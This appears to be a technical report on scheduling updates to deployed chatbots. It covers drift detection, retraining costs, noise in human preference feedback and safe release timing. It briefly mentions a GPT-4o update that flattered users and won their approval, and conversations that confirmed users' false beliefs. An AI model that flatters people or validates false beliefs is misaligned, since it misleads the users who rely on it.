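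In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This commitment may also conflict with frequent updates. If OpenAI measured satisfaction three months after a conversation and released a major update every ten weeks, as it did with GPT-4o, the results for one version would arrive after the next had replaced it.

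## When does an event-triggered update beat a calendar?

In a 2026 simulation study with nearly 4,000 runs, updating on a fixed schedule beat two common event triggers under most kinds of drift. In an ideal case, though, a trigger leaves a third as much error as a schedule for the same number of updates. It should fire only when there is something to correct, while a schedule sometimes releases an update when nothing has changed and sometimes waits weeks after something has.

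### The ideal case

Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, studied an error that wanders at random until a controller resets it to zero. For a chatbot, the error would be the distance between the present setting and the best one, and a reset would be an update. The expected squared error grows by 1 per unit of time after each reset. If the operator updates every $h$ units, its average is

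$$\frac{1}{h}\int_0^h t\,dt = \frac{h}{2}.$$

Now suppose that the operator updates whenever the error reaches $+a$ or $-a$. The squared error at that moment is always $a^2$, and since it grows by 1 per unit of time on average, the average wait is $a^2$. In the long run the error follows a triangular distribution, with a peak at zero and nothing beyond $\pm a$. The mean squared error is

$$\int_{-a}^{a} x^2\,\frac{a-|x|}{a^2}\,dx = \frac{a^2}{6}.$$

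If $h = a^2$, both operators update equally often, but the calendar leaves three times as much error as the trigger. The trigger could also match the calendar's error with a third of the updates.

Suppose that the best length for a chatbot's answers typically wanders by 10 words a day (an invented figure). Updating every nine days leaves a mean squared error of 450, or a typical error of 21 words. Updating whenever the error reaches 30 words also leads to an update every nine days on average, but the typical error is only 12 words. The fixed schedule does worse because some of its updates correct an error of just two words, while an error of 50 words may go uncorrected until the next scheduled date.

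Åström and Bernhardsson also give a larger ratio, 4.7, but it compares the trigger with a conventional controller that spreads each correction over the following interval. The factor of three compares the two schedules when both use the same kind of reset. Their later paper, *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* (2002), claims an advantage only for "some simple systems".

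### When the operator can't see the error

The calculation assumes that the operator always knows the error exactly. *Event-Triggered Communication and Control of Networked Systems for Multi-Agent Consensus* (Nowzari, Garcia and Cortés, 2017) describes this as a common idealisation in control engineering. It is reasonable for a machine with a good sensor, but a chatbot's operator has only noisy reports.

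In the earlier tracking example, a typical report was off by 1 and the best value moved by about 0.01 between reports. If the operator wants an update every 100 reports on average, the ideal threshold is 0.1. The noise in a single report is ten times that, so a trigger that responded to single reports would fire on 92% of reports even if the chatbot were already at the best value.

The operator can reduce the noise by keeping a running estimate of the best value and moving it 1% of the way towards each report, without changing the chatbot. The trigger then fires when the estimate is far enough from the chatbot's setting. The estimate's mean squared error is about 0.01 on either schedule. The factor of three applies to the rest of the error, because the estimate drifts about as fast as the best value does. If the noise and the drift are normally distributed and updates come every $n$ reports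 on average, the total error is about $0.01 + qn/2$ with a calendar and $0.01 + qn/6$ with a trigger, where $q = 0.0001$ is the drift variance.

| Average reports between updates | Error with a calendar | Error with a trigger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.027 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.510 | 0.177 | 2.9 |

A trigger therefore helps most when updates are rare and a lot of drift builds up between them. An operator who can update often gains little from a trigger, because most of the remaining error comes from noise. Delay also reduces the advantage. If each release takes as long as 200 reports take to arrive, both errors rise by 0.02, and the ratio in the middle row falls from 2.2 to 1.7.

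### The minimum waiting time

After an update, a random error can reach the threshold again almost at once, before any operator could test and release a second update. Henningsson and Cervin (2006), in *Event-Based Control over Networks*, point out that Åström and Bernhardsson's rule can't run on any real network for this reason. They add a *minimum waiting time*, a period after each update during which the operator makes no further update of the same kind. Proskurnikov and Mazo (2018), in *Lyapunov Event-triggered Stabilization with a Known Convergence Rate*, discuss a rule that can even call for infinitely many updates in a finite time, so engineers have to prove that a new rule leaves a gap between updates. With human feedback, a waiting time also helps keep late complaints about the old version from causing a second correction of the same fault.

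Henningsson and Cervin compared a calendar that updates every $T$ units of time with a trigger that waits at least $T$ between updates. The trigger gave about 20% less error with gaps between updates about 60% longer. With a higher threshold, it gave the same error as the calendar with gaps 180% longer. At equal average update rates, the calendar would have about 2.0 and 2.8 times the trigger's error in the two cases. A minimum waiting time therefore reduces the trigger's advantage only slightly if it is short compared with the usual gap between updates.

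They also warn that a badly designed trigger may be more sensitive to delay than a calendar, since an unexpected delay can leave the system in a state where the trigger never fires again. On a calendar, the next update would still happen after such a delay. Triggers are popular in engineering, but most of the evidence that they save communication comes from simulated case studies, according to Gleizer and Mazo (2021) in *Computing the sampling performance of event-triggered control*.

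### Error thresholds

The simplest practical trigger is an error threshold. Dasari, whose study supplied the nearly 4,000 runs, used one with a program that sorts examples into two classes. Retraining started when more than 27% of the program's last 200 predictions were wrong, which was about three percentage points above the normal error rate of 23.8%.

That margin is too small for 200 predictions. If errors are independent, the share in a window has a standard deviation of

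$$\sqrt{\frac{0.238 \times 0.762}{200}} \approx 0.030.$$

The threshold is only about one standard deviation above the normal rate, so about 14% of windows exceed it by chance. With 25 separate windows in 5,000 predictions, the chance of no false alarms is about 2%.

With a window of 1,600 predictions, the same threshold would be three standard deviations above the normal rate, and false alarms would be rare. But the response would be slower. If the error rate jumps to 50%, the average crosses the threshold after about 24 predictions with the short window and about 195 with the long one. Choosing a step size involves the same compromise between noise and lag.

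The operator should also empty the window after each update. Otherwise it still contains mostly the old model's errors, and the trigger may fire again before there is enough data to judge the new model.

### ADWIN

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) detects change by keeping a window of recent observations and adjusting its length. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users wouldn't have to guess how fast their data changes. It adds each new observation to the window, then compares the averages of the older and newer parts for every possible split. If the averages differ by too much for some split, it discards the older part, which an operator can use as the signal to retrain. Otherwise, the window keeps growing, so the average becomes more precise while the data is stable.

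A simple rule for "too much" follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value. The detector signals a change if

$$|\hat\mu_{\text{old}}-\hat\mu_{\text{new}}| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{old}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}\right)\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}},$$

where $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ are the numbers of observations in the two parts, $n$ is their total, and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm at each check.

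Dasari used a window of 500 observations and $\delta = 0.002$. Under the simple rule, the detector signals a change only when the error rates in the two halves of such a window differ by at least about 23 percentage points. It would signal a sudden jump from 24% to 50% after about 130 observations. But if the error rate climbs by the same amount over 1,000 observations, the two halves differ by at most about 6.5 points, so the detector will usually miss the change even though the error rate still reaches 50%.

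A larger $\delta$ or a longer window would make slow changes easier to detect. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove bounds on ADWIN's estimation error under both sudden and gradual change. They note that Bifet and Gavaldà's original analysis isn't strictly correct but still regard ADWIN as one of the best detectors.

Komiyama and colleagues also built ADWIN into a bandit method. Most methods for changing rewards keep giving some users the apparently worse versions in order to notice if one improves. This adds regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ users even if nothing changes. The new method avoids these trials and restarts learning when ADWIN detects a change in the versions already in use. Its guarantee holds only if the versions change together. A shift in what users want might affect all versions of a chatbot at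 once, but it could also improve just one.

### Counting the cost of an update

A change detector tests whether something has changed, which doesn't settle whether an update is worth its cost. *When to retrain a machine learning model* turns this into a calculation. Let $c$ be the cost of retraining, $e$ the cost of one mistake and $N$ the number of predictions in each period. If the operator retrains $R$ times in $T$ periods, the total cost is

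$$C = eN\left(\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN},$$

where $p_t$ is the expected error rate in period $t$ of the model then in use. The ratio $\alpha$ expresses the cost of retraining in units of error rate. Suppose that retraining costs $5,000, each mistake costs $1, and the model makes 50,000 predictions a month (all invented). Then $\alpha = 0.1$, so retraining is worthwhile if it reduces the error rate by 3 percentage points for four months, but not for three.

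Deciding when to retrain is difficult because the operator has to compare the current model's future error rate with that of a model that doesn't exist yet. The researchers start with a handful of earlier models and test each on the data that came after it. They then fit a simple regression that predicts a model's error rate from its training date, the date it is used, the time between the two, and a summary of how much the data has shifted. The regression gives a range of likely error rates, from which they calculate a range of total costs for retraining now and for keeping the old model. The operator retrains if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower for retraining. The researchers refit the regression as each new period adds data.

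In some cases the operator can rule out retraining without a forecast. If training on data one period newer never changes the error rate by more than $L$, the best schedule contains at most $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$ retrainings. With $L = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.64$ and $T = 8$ periods (again invented numbers), the limit is zero.

The tests covered seven datasets, two of them artificial. The method had the lowest total cost, summed over ten values of $\alpha$, on six of the seven. On the other, flight delays, an earlier cost-aware method called CARA did slightly better. Compared with the next best method, the cost was 18% lower for identifying animals in photographs (in only three trials) and 5% lower for predicting electricity prices, but less than 0.5% lower on three other datasets.

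The electricity data shows why the cost ratio is useful. The method retrained 0.1 times on average when the cost of retraining was high ($\alpha = 0.9$) and 2.5 times when it was low ($\alpha = 0.1$). A perfect forecaster would not have retrained at all in the first case and would have retrained 5.6 times in the second. A version of ADWIN that monitored the mix of correct answers in the data retrained once on average in both cases, because its trigger doesn't depend on cost.

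The same results include a calendar whose interval CARA chose from past data. This calendar cost more than ADWIN at the 5% setting on six of the seven datasets, but less than two other change detectors at the same setting on five. Whether a trigger beats a calendar can therefore depend on which detector the operator chooses. The test also assumed that a new model enters service as soon as the operator decides to retrain, which favours methods that wait for a change before acting.

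A chatbot operator would have trouble setting $\alpha$, since nobody knows how much harm a flattering answer does. The researchers report that moderate errors in $\alpha$ only slightly worsened their method's results. But someone still has to choose the value, and users and the company may want different ones.

### Dasari's comparison

Dasari's simulation allows for release delays and gives every schedule the same limited number of retrainings. In the main tests, a stream of 10,000 artificial examples arrives one at a time, and the rule that determines the correct class changes at example 5,000. The study covers three kinds of drift:

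- *Abrupt* drift switches the rule at once.
- *Gradual* drift changes it over 1,000 examples.
- *Recurring* drift switches it back and forth every 1,000 examples.

The operator may retrain 5, 10 or 20 times in total. Between the decision to retrain and the new model's release, 11, 105 or 520 examples pass, and the operator can't start another retraining until the release. Extra runs used delays from 3 to 2,050 examples. Dasari also tested two streams built from real records, one of network attacks and one of loan defaults. Including these, the study had 3,933 runs.

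Each schedule ran in two learning modes. The table covers the mode in which the model stays fixed between retrainings, and shows its average accuracy on the artificial data after drift began.

| Schedule | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

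The calendar's lead under abrupt and gradual drift was statistically significant. The triggers did better under recurring drift, where scheduled retraining coincides with a switch only by luck, but the error threshold's 4.1-point lead could be due to chance ($p = 0.138$ after correction for multiple comparisons). The calendar also led on the real records. After an abrupt change in the network data, the model retrained on a calendar was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the threshold and 61.8% for ADWIN. These results are much less certain, because each real dataset provided only three versions of the stream.

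In the other mode, the model makes a small update after every example, in addition to any full retraining, and the retraining schedule hardly mattered. On the artificial data, the calendar and both triggers reached about 77%, as did the model that was never fully retrained. None of 54 comparisons, including those on the real records, showed a difference that met Dasari's standard for practical importance. Even a delay of 2,050 examples had no measurable effect, because the small updates had already adapted the model before a full retraining could finish. On the loan data, the calendar did slightly worse than no retraining (70.2% against 71.5%). Dasari suggests this was because each retraining used a small set of recent examples and discarded some of what the model had learned earlier.

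### How the triggers wasted their updates

With a fixed model and the shortest delay, the error threshold triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift and none after it. The average allowance was also 11.7, so false alarms had used all of it by then. Across all delays, the threshold used 66–77% of its allowance before the drift, while the calendar used about half because the drift came halfway through the stream.

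ADWIN had the opposite problem and used only 30% of its allowance under gradual drift, which fits the calculation above. But on a set of credit card transactions that Dasari rejected for the main study, ADWIN used up its allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. Only 3.5% of those transactions were fraudulent, and Dasari blames this imbalance for the erratic error rate. Explicit complaints about a chatbot are also rare, so the same settings could produce too few alarms on one stream of feedback and too many on another.

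With 20 retrainings allowed, the calendar schedule had one every 500 examples. When each took 520 examples to finish, every other scheduled retraining was skipped because the previous one was still in progress, so half of the allowance went unused. An operator can avoid this by keeping the interval between updates longer than the time needed to train and release one.

Under abrupt drift, the error threshold's accuracy rose from 49.3% with the shortest delay to 71.7% with a delay of 520, about the same as the calendar's average of 70.3% over all delays. With the longer delay, the ban on overlapping retrainings acted as an accidental minimum waiting time, which reduced the number of retrainings before the drift to 3.7 and left 4.2 for afterwards. The calendar's large overall lead under abrupt drift may therefore be due less to a general weakness of triggers than to a threshold set close to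 the normal error rate, with no deliberate waiting time. Dasari didn't test a better designed version, so it isn't known how much of the lead would remain.

### Why the theory and the experiment disagree

Unlike Åström and Bernhardsson's trigger, which never gives a false alarm or reacts late, Dasari's triggers did both. False alarms were especially harmful because retrainings were limited, so an early mistake left fewer updates for the rest of the stream. Most operators have a budget that renews each month or quarter. A false alarm in March would do them less harm, because they could still respond to a real change in June.

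In the ideal case, an update also removes the whole error, but retraining may leave some of it, particularly if the trigger fires soon after the change. Suppose a detector signals a change 130 examples after it happens, and the operator retrains on the latest 500. Almost three quarters of the training data then predates the change. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes this approach, called a sliding window, from retraining on the full history, where the new examples would make up an even smaller share. The operator may need to retrain again once more data has come in. A calendar schedules that automatically, but a trigger prompts it only if it fires again.

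The result also depends on how a study counts updates. Dasari gives no credit for unused retrainings, so when ADWIN retrains less often, only the lost accuracy affects its result. *When to retrain a machine learning model* penalizes every retraining, and there ADWIN usually beat the calendar. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), the calendar retrains on every batch of data and the trigger only on batches where it detects drift. The trigger therefore can't retrain more often than the calendar, so its accuracy, rather than its lower number of retrainings, has to show whether it retrained at good times.

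### What carries over to language models

Dasari's paper is a preprint by a single author, and most of its statistical evidence comes from artificial data and a linear classifier, one of the simplest models in machine learning. The code and the results of every run are public, which makes the work easier to check. The paper's lessons about counting updates should apply to almost any model. A false alarm uses staff time and computing power whatever the model's size, and a release pipeline that takes three weeks can't support an update every two weeks.

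The finding that per-observation updates make the schedule irrelevant is much less likely to carry over. In the simulation, the correct answer arrived immediately after each prediction, and each update took effect without testing. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer doesn't include the correct answer, and the person who gave it may be mistaken or dishonest. Dasari expects late labels to make triggers perform even worse, but didn't test this. The operator of a language model would also have to check each update for catastrophic forgetting.

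Choosing a trigger is also harder when the feedback consists of opinions. A rise in a classifier's error rate means the classifier is making more mistakes, but a fall in a chatbot's approval rating might come from a change in preferences, a different mix of users or an organised campaign. If people knew the threshold, they could organise a campaign to trigger an update deliberately.

Until someone tests these schedules on language models, a calendar is the safer default for routine retraining on ratings. The case for a trigger is strongest when the measurement is clear, the change is large and the response is easy to reverse. OpenAI's withdrawal of an o4-mini version after a rise in content flags met at least some of these conditions, and waiting for the next scheduled release would have left the problem in place. However, a trigger based on user approval wouldn't have caught the flattering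 GPT-4o update, because users liked it.

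## How can a real change in people's preferences be told from noise?

Some of the noise in feedback comes from people who answer the same question differently on different days without having changed their minds. The most direct way to tell this noise from a real change is to ask the same people the same questions several times.

### Repeated choices between kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, years of life the transplant would add, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and people took part in up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered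 so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

*Response stability* is the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match their most common answer. Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten scores 80%. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other.

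This measure ignores the order of the answers. A participant who chose A five times and then B five times has probably changed her mind, but she scores 50%, the same as someone who alternated between them. Random answers also score fairly high, since a person who chose each of the ten answers by tossing a coin would get about 62% on average.

Keswani and colleagues therefore also measured *model stability*. For each person and session, they fitted a simple statistical model that estimates how much each fact influenced the choices. They then compared two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs of patients and calculated

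$$\frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the models agree and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the models agree on 85% of pairs and chance would produce 50%, the result is 0.7. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Noise lowers this score too, because inconsistent answers make the estimates unreliable. The score fell as the time between sessions grew, which is better evidence of real change, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). If noise were the only cause, answers given a day apart would differ as much as answers given a week apart.

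The researchers divided participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated questions | Models of each session | People | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but they began by using more facts |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many facts, with little change |
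| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They kept changing how much weight each fact got |

AI models predicted the choices of the last group worst. A small neural network trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable one. For GPT-2, an older language model that the researchers trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors than the small network in every group.

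A model can have a higher error rate without having fallen behind. If someone randomly departs from a settled view in 20% of their answers, even a perfect model of that view will get roughly 20% of them wrong. But in the most unstable group, the error rate also rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was statistically significant in three of four tests, which suggests that some of the instability was more than constant noise.

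### How many changed answers are enough?

An operator can use the same method to test for drift. Suppose that when people answer a question twice within an hour, 10% of the second answers differ from the first. This is the noise level. A month later, the operator asks again and finds that 14 of 100 answers have changed (all numbers in this example are invented). If noise alone were at work, the expected number would be 10, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 3$. The result is therefore

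$$z = \frac{14 - 10}{3} \approx 1.3$$

standard deviations above expectation. Noise would produce 14 or more changes about one time in eight, so this proves little. With 140 changes in 1,000 answers, the percentage is the same but $z$ is about 4.2, and noise would produce such a result less than once in 10,000 times.

Two common mistakes make this test look stronger than it is. One is to treat the noise level as known. If the 10% is itself an estimate from 1,000 pairs of answers, $z$ falls from 4.2 to about 2.8. The other is to treat several answers from one person as independent. If 100 people answer ten questions each, and the correlation between one person's changes is 0.1, $z$ falls from 4.2 to about 3.1. The operator also has to repeat the same questions, because a harder set would produce more changed answers even if nobody's views had changed.

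The test can also estimate how many views have really changed. If noise makes two answers differ with probability $d$, and a share $c$ of people switch sides in between, the share of answers that differ is

$$D = d + c\,(1 - 2d).$$

With $d = 10\%$ and $D = 14\%$, $c$ is 5%. The factor $1 - 2d$ is below 1 because noise sometimes hides a real change.

Judgements of chatbot answers can be much noisier than this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT questions and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 74% of cases where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. Some of the other judgements may have changed to "about the same" rather than to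 the other answer.

If the remaining 32% were all reversals caused by noise, each judgement would differ from the person's settled view about 20% of the time ($2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$). This is close to the result for the hardest kidney questions. At that noise level, a real change in 5% of views would raise the share of differing answers by only 1.8 percentage points, and the operator would need about 12,000 answers to reach the same $z$ of 4.2.

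An operator can reduce the noise by counting only strong preferences, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did when it tested its models. But if people's tastes change gradually, they may call a new style slightly better for some time before they call it much better. An operator using this filter would then notice the change later.

### What the count can't explain

Even if 140 of 1,000 answers change, the count alone doesn't show why people changed them. They may have thought about the question more carefully, lost interest in the survey, or reacted to a news story. The system itself may have changed what they want. Drift detectors can't show why answers changed either.

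The 196 people in the two groups with stable answers relied on fewer facts as the study went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that this could be mental fatigue, in which case an operator might reasonably ignore the change. It could also be that people form preferences by starting with many considerations and discovering which matter. Two days between sessions should be enough to recover from tiredness, but perhaps not from boredom with the task.

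A different study design might settle this, but more data of the same kind wouldn't. To check for fatigue, an operator can give some people a much shorter questionnaire and see whether they simplify less. To check for a reaction to the news, it can ask again after a few weeks.

The study's sample and length also limit its conclusions. Keswani and colleagues left out sessions in which people failed attention checks, and only 132 people completed all five sessions. If careless people were more likely to drop out, the noise level in the general public is higher than 6–20%. The study lasted two weeks at most, and larger changes in moral views may take longer.

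### When different people answer

Most operators count ratings from the few users who choose to give them, rather than asking the same people twice. *Reading Between the Lines* found that 372 developers at Google used the thumbs buttons on about 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations with a coding assistant. According to *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025), satisfied and dissatisfied users click feedback buttons more often than users with neutral opinions.

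Let $q$ be the share of users who are satisfied, and let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the shares of satisfied and dissatisfied users who leave a rating. If everyone rates honestly, the approval rate that the operator sees is

$$\frac{q\,r_+}{q\,r_+ + (1-q)\,r_-}.$$

Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied, and that 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. Then 100,000 users will leave 800 thumbs-up and 800 thumbs-down, so only 50% of ratings are positive. This bias doesn't hide changes in satisfaction as long as the response rates stay the same. If satisfaction falls to 70%, the share of positive ratings falls to 37%, which exaggerates the decline but shows the right direction.

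A change in response rates can look like a change in preferences. If dissatisfied users become half as likely to leave a rating, perhaps because they have given up on complaining, approval rises from 50% to 67% although nobody is happier. The resulting 800 positive and 400 negative ratings would also fit a rise in satisfaction to 90% with a slightly lower response rate among satisfied users. A significance test could confirm that approval had risen, but not which explanation was correct.

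In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite a commercial system with 34% approval and an estimated true quality of 83%, though the estimate comes from their own earlier publication. To test their correction, they took about 10,000 chatbot answers, 62.5% of which GPT-4 had rated as good, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to respond when dissatisfied. The simulated users' approval rate was only 26%.

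Statistical corrections without outside information still missed the true figure by 22 to 33 percentage points. As in the example above, this is because the operator has to estimate three unknowns for each topic from only two numbers, the total ratings and the positive ratings. When Morandi and Viswanathan added rough assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond, the estimate improved to 55%, with a 95% interval of 38% to 72%. But when the simulated users were equally likely to respond whether satisfied or not, this method was off by 12.5 points, while the plain approval rate was off by only 2.5.

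Morandi and Viswanathan think operators can get the necessary assumptions from any feedback system. This seems too optimistic, because a log of ratings doesn't show how many dissatisfied users gave no rating. To find out, the operator would have to survey a random sample of users, including those who never rate anything.

Surveys have selection problems too. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of AI chatbot users, 81% of those who finished the survey used chatbots daily, compared with 29% of those who completed only part of it. The two groups' satisfaction with ChatGPT didn't differ significantly, but that comparison included only 20 people who hadn't finished.

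*Who's in Charge?* (2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret a trend in real ratings. The researchers sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025 and looked for ones that might weaken users' judgement, for example by confirming false beliefs or making personal decisions for them. The share of these conversations rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards riskier topics couldn't fully explain the trend, because the share also rose within those topics.

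The researchers could not identify the cause. Users might have become more open about their problems, or more vulnerable people might have started to leave ratings. As Claude improved, basic errors may also have prompted fewer ratings, which would have made every other kind of conversation a larger share of the total. The study used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones, so it had no year-old random sample for comparison.

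On the social network X, new raters can change the overall rating of a text that hasn't changed. Its Community Notes are short corrections that volunteers write and rate, and X displays a note once people with different viewpoints have found it helpful. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30% of the 43,782 displayed notes later lost their helpful status. Displaying a note brought in many more ratings, and people whose views differed from the note writer's became more negative. An operator who saw only the totals might conclude that people had changed their minds, when much of the difference may have come from new raters.

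The simplest protection is to ask a fixed panel of users the same questions at regular intervals and replace those who leave with similar people. The operator can then compare the panel's answers with incoming ratings. If approval falls in the ratings but not in the panel, the drop more likely reflects a change in who is rating than a change in preferences.

### Which preference should the system follow?

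Once the operator has established that the same people really did change their answers, it still has to decide whether to follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average of the two, or what people would choose after careful reflection. Keswani and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on why the preference changed.

The later preference is the obvious choice if people have learned something or worked out what they want. Following it also respects their right to change their minds. But the latest answer may reflect a bad day. A system that changes a lot after every rating follows the latest preference, even if nobody decided that it should.

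When people have become tired or careless, it may be better to rely on their earlier preferences, since their first answers took more of the facts into account. But an operator could use this argument to dismiss any change it dislikes. If it suspects fatigue, it should therefore postpone the update and ask again with fewer questions, instead of assuming that the old answers were better.

An *average* works well if the differences between answers are only noise. If people have changed their minds, it may describe a policy they never supported. For example, someone who first prioritized the longest wait and now cares only about years of life gained never wanted to weight the two equally. Averaging suits a batch schedule, provided the batch doesn't mix answers from before and after a real change.

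The *reflective* preference is closest to what Keswani and colleagues call the "ideal" preference, the one a user considers morally right. They expect people to trust a system more if it follows this preference. However, it is hard to identify in practice. More thinking time doesn't necessarily produce steadier answers, since participants who took longer to decide were slightly less consistent, even after the researchers controlled for each question's difficulty.

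One approach is a cooling-off period, in which the operator waits and asks again before acting. Suppose that 5% of users have really changed their minds about a preference stored in a chatbot's memory, such as how formal its replies should be, and that each answer a user gives the operator differs from their real preference 20% of the time. The 5% is invented, and the 20% comes from the earlier estimate for chatbot comparisons.

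| Answers in a row that contradict the stored preference | Chance that the user has really changed | Share of real changes that pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 80% |
| 2 | 46% | 64% |
| 3 | 77% | 51% |

If the chatbot updated its memory after a single contradictory answer, it would usually be wrong. Requiring three in a row prevents most of these mistakes but misses about half of the real changes on the first attempt. The answers also need to be far enough apart that one bad mood or news story doesn't affect all of them, which delays the update further.

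The operator can also ask people for their reasons, which Keswani and colleagues recommend because choices alone don't show why people made them. A user who says "I've started a new job and my clients expect formal emails" has given a good reason to update at once. However, people don't always describe their own decisions accurately. In the kidney study, the two groups with the most stable answers had the largest gap between how important they said each fact was and how important their choices implied it was. They probably named more facts than they used.

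When people remain inconsistent, Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing this out to them. A chatbot could tell a user that she asked for short answers in March but has asked for more detail four times since, and let her choose. This works for settings that affect one person. For weights that everyone shares, the operator can ask only a sample of users, and after thinking it over, some may want the old behaviour back while others prefer the new one.

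## How much evidence should a new version need before it replaces the old one?

Even when an operator knows what people want, the next version may serve them worse. The latest feedback may be unrepresentative, or a fix for one fault may cause another. Each update is another chance for this to happen, so frequent updates increase the risk. An operator can reduce it by waiting until a new version is very likely to be better, or by testing each version before most users get it.

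### How waiting makes an update safer

Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, calculate how much waiting helps. In their setup, an operator keeps training candidate versions on a growing set of data. Each period, the newest candidate's quality rises by $\mu$ on average. The change has standard deviation $\sigma$, which reflects real variation in quality rather than measurement error.

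After $h$ periods, the newest candidate is better than the version in use by $\mu h$ on average. The random part of the difference has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt{h}$, because the ups and downs partly cancel. If the changes are normally distributed, the chance that an update makes things worse is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu\sqrt{h}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The table uses the invented value $\mu/\sigma = 0.1$ and covers 3,600 periods.

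| Periods between updates | Chance that an update does harm | Updates | Expected harmful updates | Average lag behind the newest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 36 | 5.7 | 50 periods |
| 400 | 2.3% | 9 | 0.2 | 200 periods |
| 900 | 0.13% | 4 | 0.005 | 450 periods |

Waiting nine times as long between updates reduces the expected number of harmful updates about a thousandfold, because there are fewer updates and each is much less likely to be harmful. But users also wait nine times as long for improvements. In this model, an operator that cared only about average quality would release every candidate immediately, since the newest is always the best on average. Waiting makes sense only if a decline in quality does damage that the average doesn't capture, such as breaking a product that another company has built on the AI system.

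The right wait depends heavily on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. If the ratio halves, the operator has to wait four times as long for the same safety. Stricter safety requirements lengthen the wait much less. In the example, evenly spaced updates about 230 periods apart lead to one expected harmful update. Reducing that number to 0.1 requires a wait of about 490 periods, reducing it to 0.01 requires about 810, and reducing it to 0.001 requires about 1,160. Each tenfold reduction therefore adds 260 to 350 periods.

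For a long horizon of $T$ periods and a limit of $\varepsilon$ expected harmful updates, Zhou and colleagues prove that the best wait is about

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2\left[\ln\frac{T}{\varepsilon} - \frac{3}{2}\ln\ln\frac{T}{\varepsilon}\right],$$

with a remaining error in the brackets that stays bounded as $T$ grows. That error can still be large. In the example with $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives about 1,000 periods instead of 230, so it is more useful for seeing what affects the wait than for setting a date.

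### Searching for the best schedule

Models often improve quickly at first and slowly later, so evenly spaced updates are rarely ideal. Zhou and colleagues look for the update schedule that gives the highest average quality while staying within the limit $\varepsilon$. The operator has to fix this schedule before seeing the candidates, as makers of medical software may have to when they ask regulators to approve changes in advance.

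If candidates improve on average, the operator should always release the newest one when it updates. A schedule is then a list of update dates, which can be written as a path from each date to the next. With four periods, the path 1 → 2 → 4 → 5 keeps the first candidate for one period, the second for two and the fourth for one, and 5 marks the end. The value of each step is the expected quality of the version in service multiplied by the time it serves, minus the probability that the next version on the path is worse.

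With 60 dates there are more than 500 quadrillion possible paths. The search avoids listing them all by working forward through the dates. For each date and amount of risk, it stores only the best path, which it uses to find the best paths to later dates. The rewards and risks come from past training runs, in which the operator can count how often a later version was worse than an earlier one.

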